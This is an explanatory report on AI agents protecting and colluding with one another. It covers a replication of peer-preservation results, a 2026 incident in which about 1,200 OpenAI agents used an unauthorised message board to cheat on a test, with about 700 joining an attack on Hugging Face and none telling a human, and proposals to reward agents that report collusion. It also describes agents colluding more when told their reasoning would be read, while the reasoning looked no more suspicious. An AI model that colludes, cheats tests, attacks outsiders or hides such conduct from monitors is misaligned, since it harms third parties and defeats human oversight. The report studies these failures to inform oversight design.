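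Song's team does not know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role or copying human behaviour from their training data. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication that casts doubt on solidarity. Most of the original trends reappeared in new tests of five of the models. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also failed to reproduce its published results for Gemini 3 Flash when it retested the model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the service.

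The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AIs. This makes it less likely that the models were siding with AIs against humans, but a model that won't fail a colleague is still a poor enforcer, whether that colleague is a human or an AI.

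More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of its peers and GPT-5.2 less protective. In one family of open-weight models, larger versions tended to protect peers less, though not with every increase in size. How often one model protects its peers is therefore a weak guide to how often another will.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, outside a designed experiment, a large group of OpenAI's agents had a chance to report one another. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research,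 and two METR employees spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay about the report, says that none of the agents informed a human. One agent judged that another was acting maliciously and declined to take part, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. But declining does little to stop an attack if hundreds of other agents continue and nobody reports it.

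If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently and had even a 0.5 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 400. Either each agent's chance was tiny, or the agents were not deciding independently. The essay says that most were copies of one model, which would help explain why they made the same choice. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses for released models, so those models might have behaved differently.

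According to the essay, the investigators relied on a model closely related to the one under investigation to search the 63,000 messages the agents had left. If models sometimes slant their reports to protect a peer, investigators need a way to check what such a model leaves out.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a model can make the same choice without communicating. Teo also had models play a game in which 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Human guesses spread widely around an average of about 37. Copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always chose 44.44. The copies' guesses hardly varied even when Teo raised the setting that makes a model's answers more random.

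Mixing model sizes and settings restored most of the variety. On Teo's measure of how widely guesses spread, a single version scored 0.11, a mixture scored 0.18 and humans scored 0.20. All these versions came from one developer, but Affonso's benchmark hints that models from different developers may vary widely, since the most cooperative of its 25 models cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Models that differ so much seem unlikely to settle on the same response to a breach without a rule.

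Copies could be better enforcers because they choose alike. When the five enforcers of the vague tax law judged independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of recognising a breach, they resisted together 53 per cent of the time. Five copies with the same 70 per cent chance would always agree, so they would succeed 70 per cent of the time. But copies are less useful when a single warning would be enough, as with the AIs that check plans in Drexler's proposal.

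The number game does not show that models can coordinate on purpose, because its players gain nothing by matching. Teo cites work by Elif Akata and colleagues in which a capable model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model did badly in a game where two players want to match but prefer different outcomes. The human players who chose between X and Y for slightly unequal payments had the same difficulty, and so would AIs that each preferred a different limit.

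### Rewarding agents that report others

If agents will not report one another voluntarily, an overseer could reward them for doing so. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) borrows this idea from competition law. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. The paper proposes similar immunity for the first AI agent that reports collusion and hands over its records, with smaller benefits for those that report later. A platform could also run agents whose only job is to find and report collusion.

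Suppose two agents each gain 10 from colluding if neither reports it. If only one reports, it gets 0 and the other loses 20. If both report, each has an even chance of reporting first, so each loses 10 on average. An agent should report if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. This is a stag hunt, and two agents that trust each other not to report will keep quiet.

Now suppose the first agent to report also receives a reward of 12. If the other agent stays silent, an agent gains 12 by reporting and 10 by staying silent. If the other agent reports, it loses an average of 4 by reporting and 20 by staying silent. Each agent is therefore better off reporting whatever the other does. The overseer has put the colluders in a prisoner's dilemma, as Idowu and colleagues recommend.

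This could still fail if the agents are copies of one model. If two copies expect to make the same choice, each compares gaining 10 if both stay silent with losing 4 if both report. The reward would have to exceed 40 for reporting to be the better choice. Overseers would do better to pair agents that reason differently.

The scheme also assumes that agents respond to incentives as firms do. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents someone would monitor their behaviour or their written reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one version of the experiment, agents colluded significantly more when told that someone would read their reasoning. The reasoning looked no more suspicious, so an overseer who relied on reading it would have missed the change.

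Penalties for those who do not report raise further problems. An overseer can lower a learning agent's score, take away some of its tools or exclude it from a market. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, large enough penalties almost eliminated price-fixing between learning programs. But the overseer in a real market has to work out which agents colluded and which merely arrived at similar prices. A ban could also be easier to escape than a truck maker's fine, because a developer could replace the banned agent with a slightly altered copy under a new name.

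Rewards may also produce false accusations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 dealings between agents is collusive, and an agent watching them reports 90 per cent of the collusive ones and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Only about 8 per cent of its reports would be correct. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able, and perhaps obliged, to blow the whistle, but only within an institution that verifies their reports and guards against abuse.
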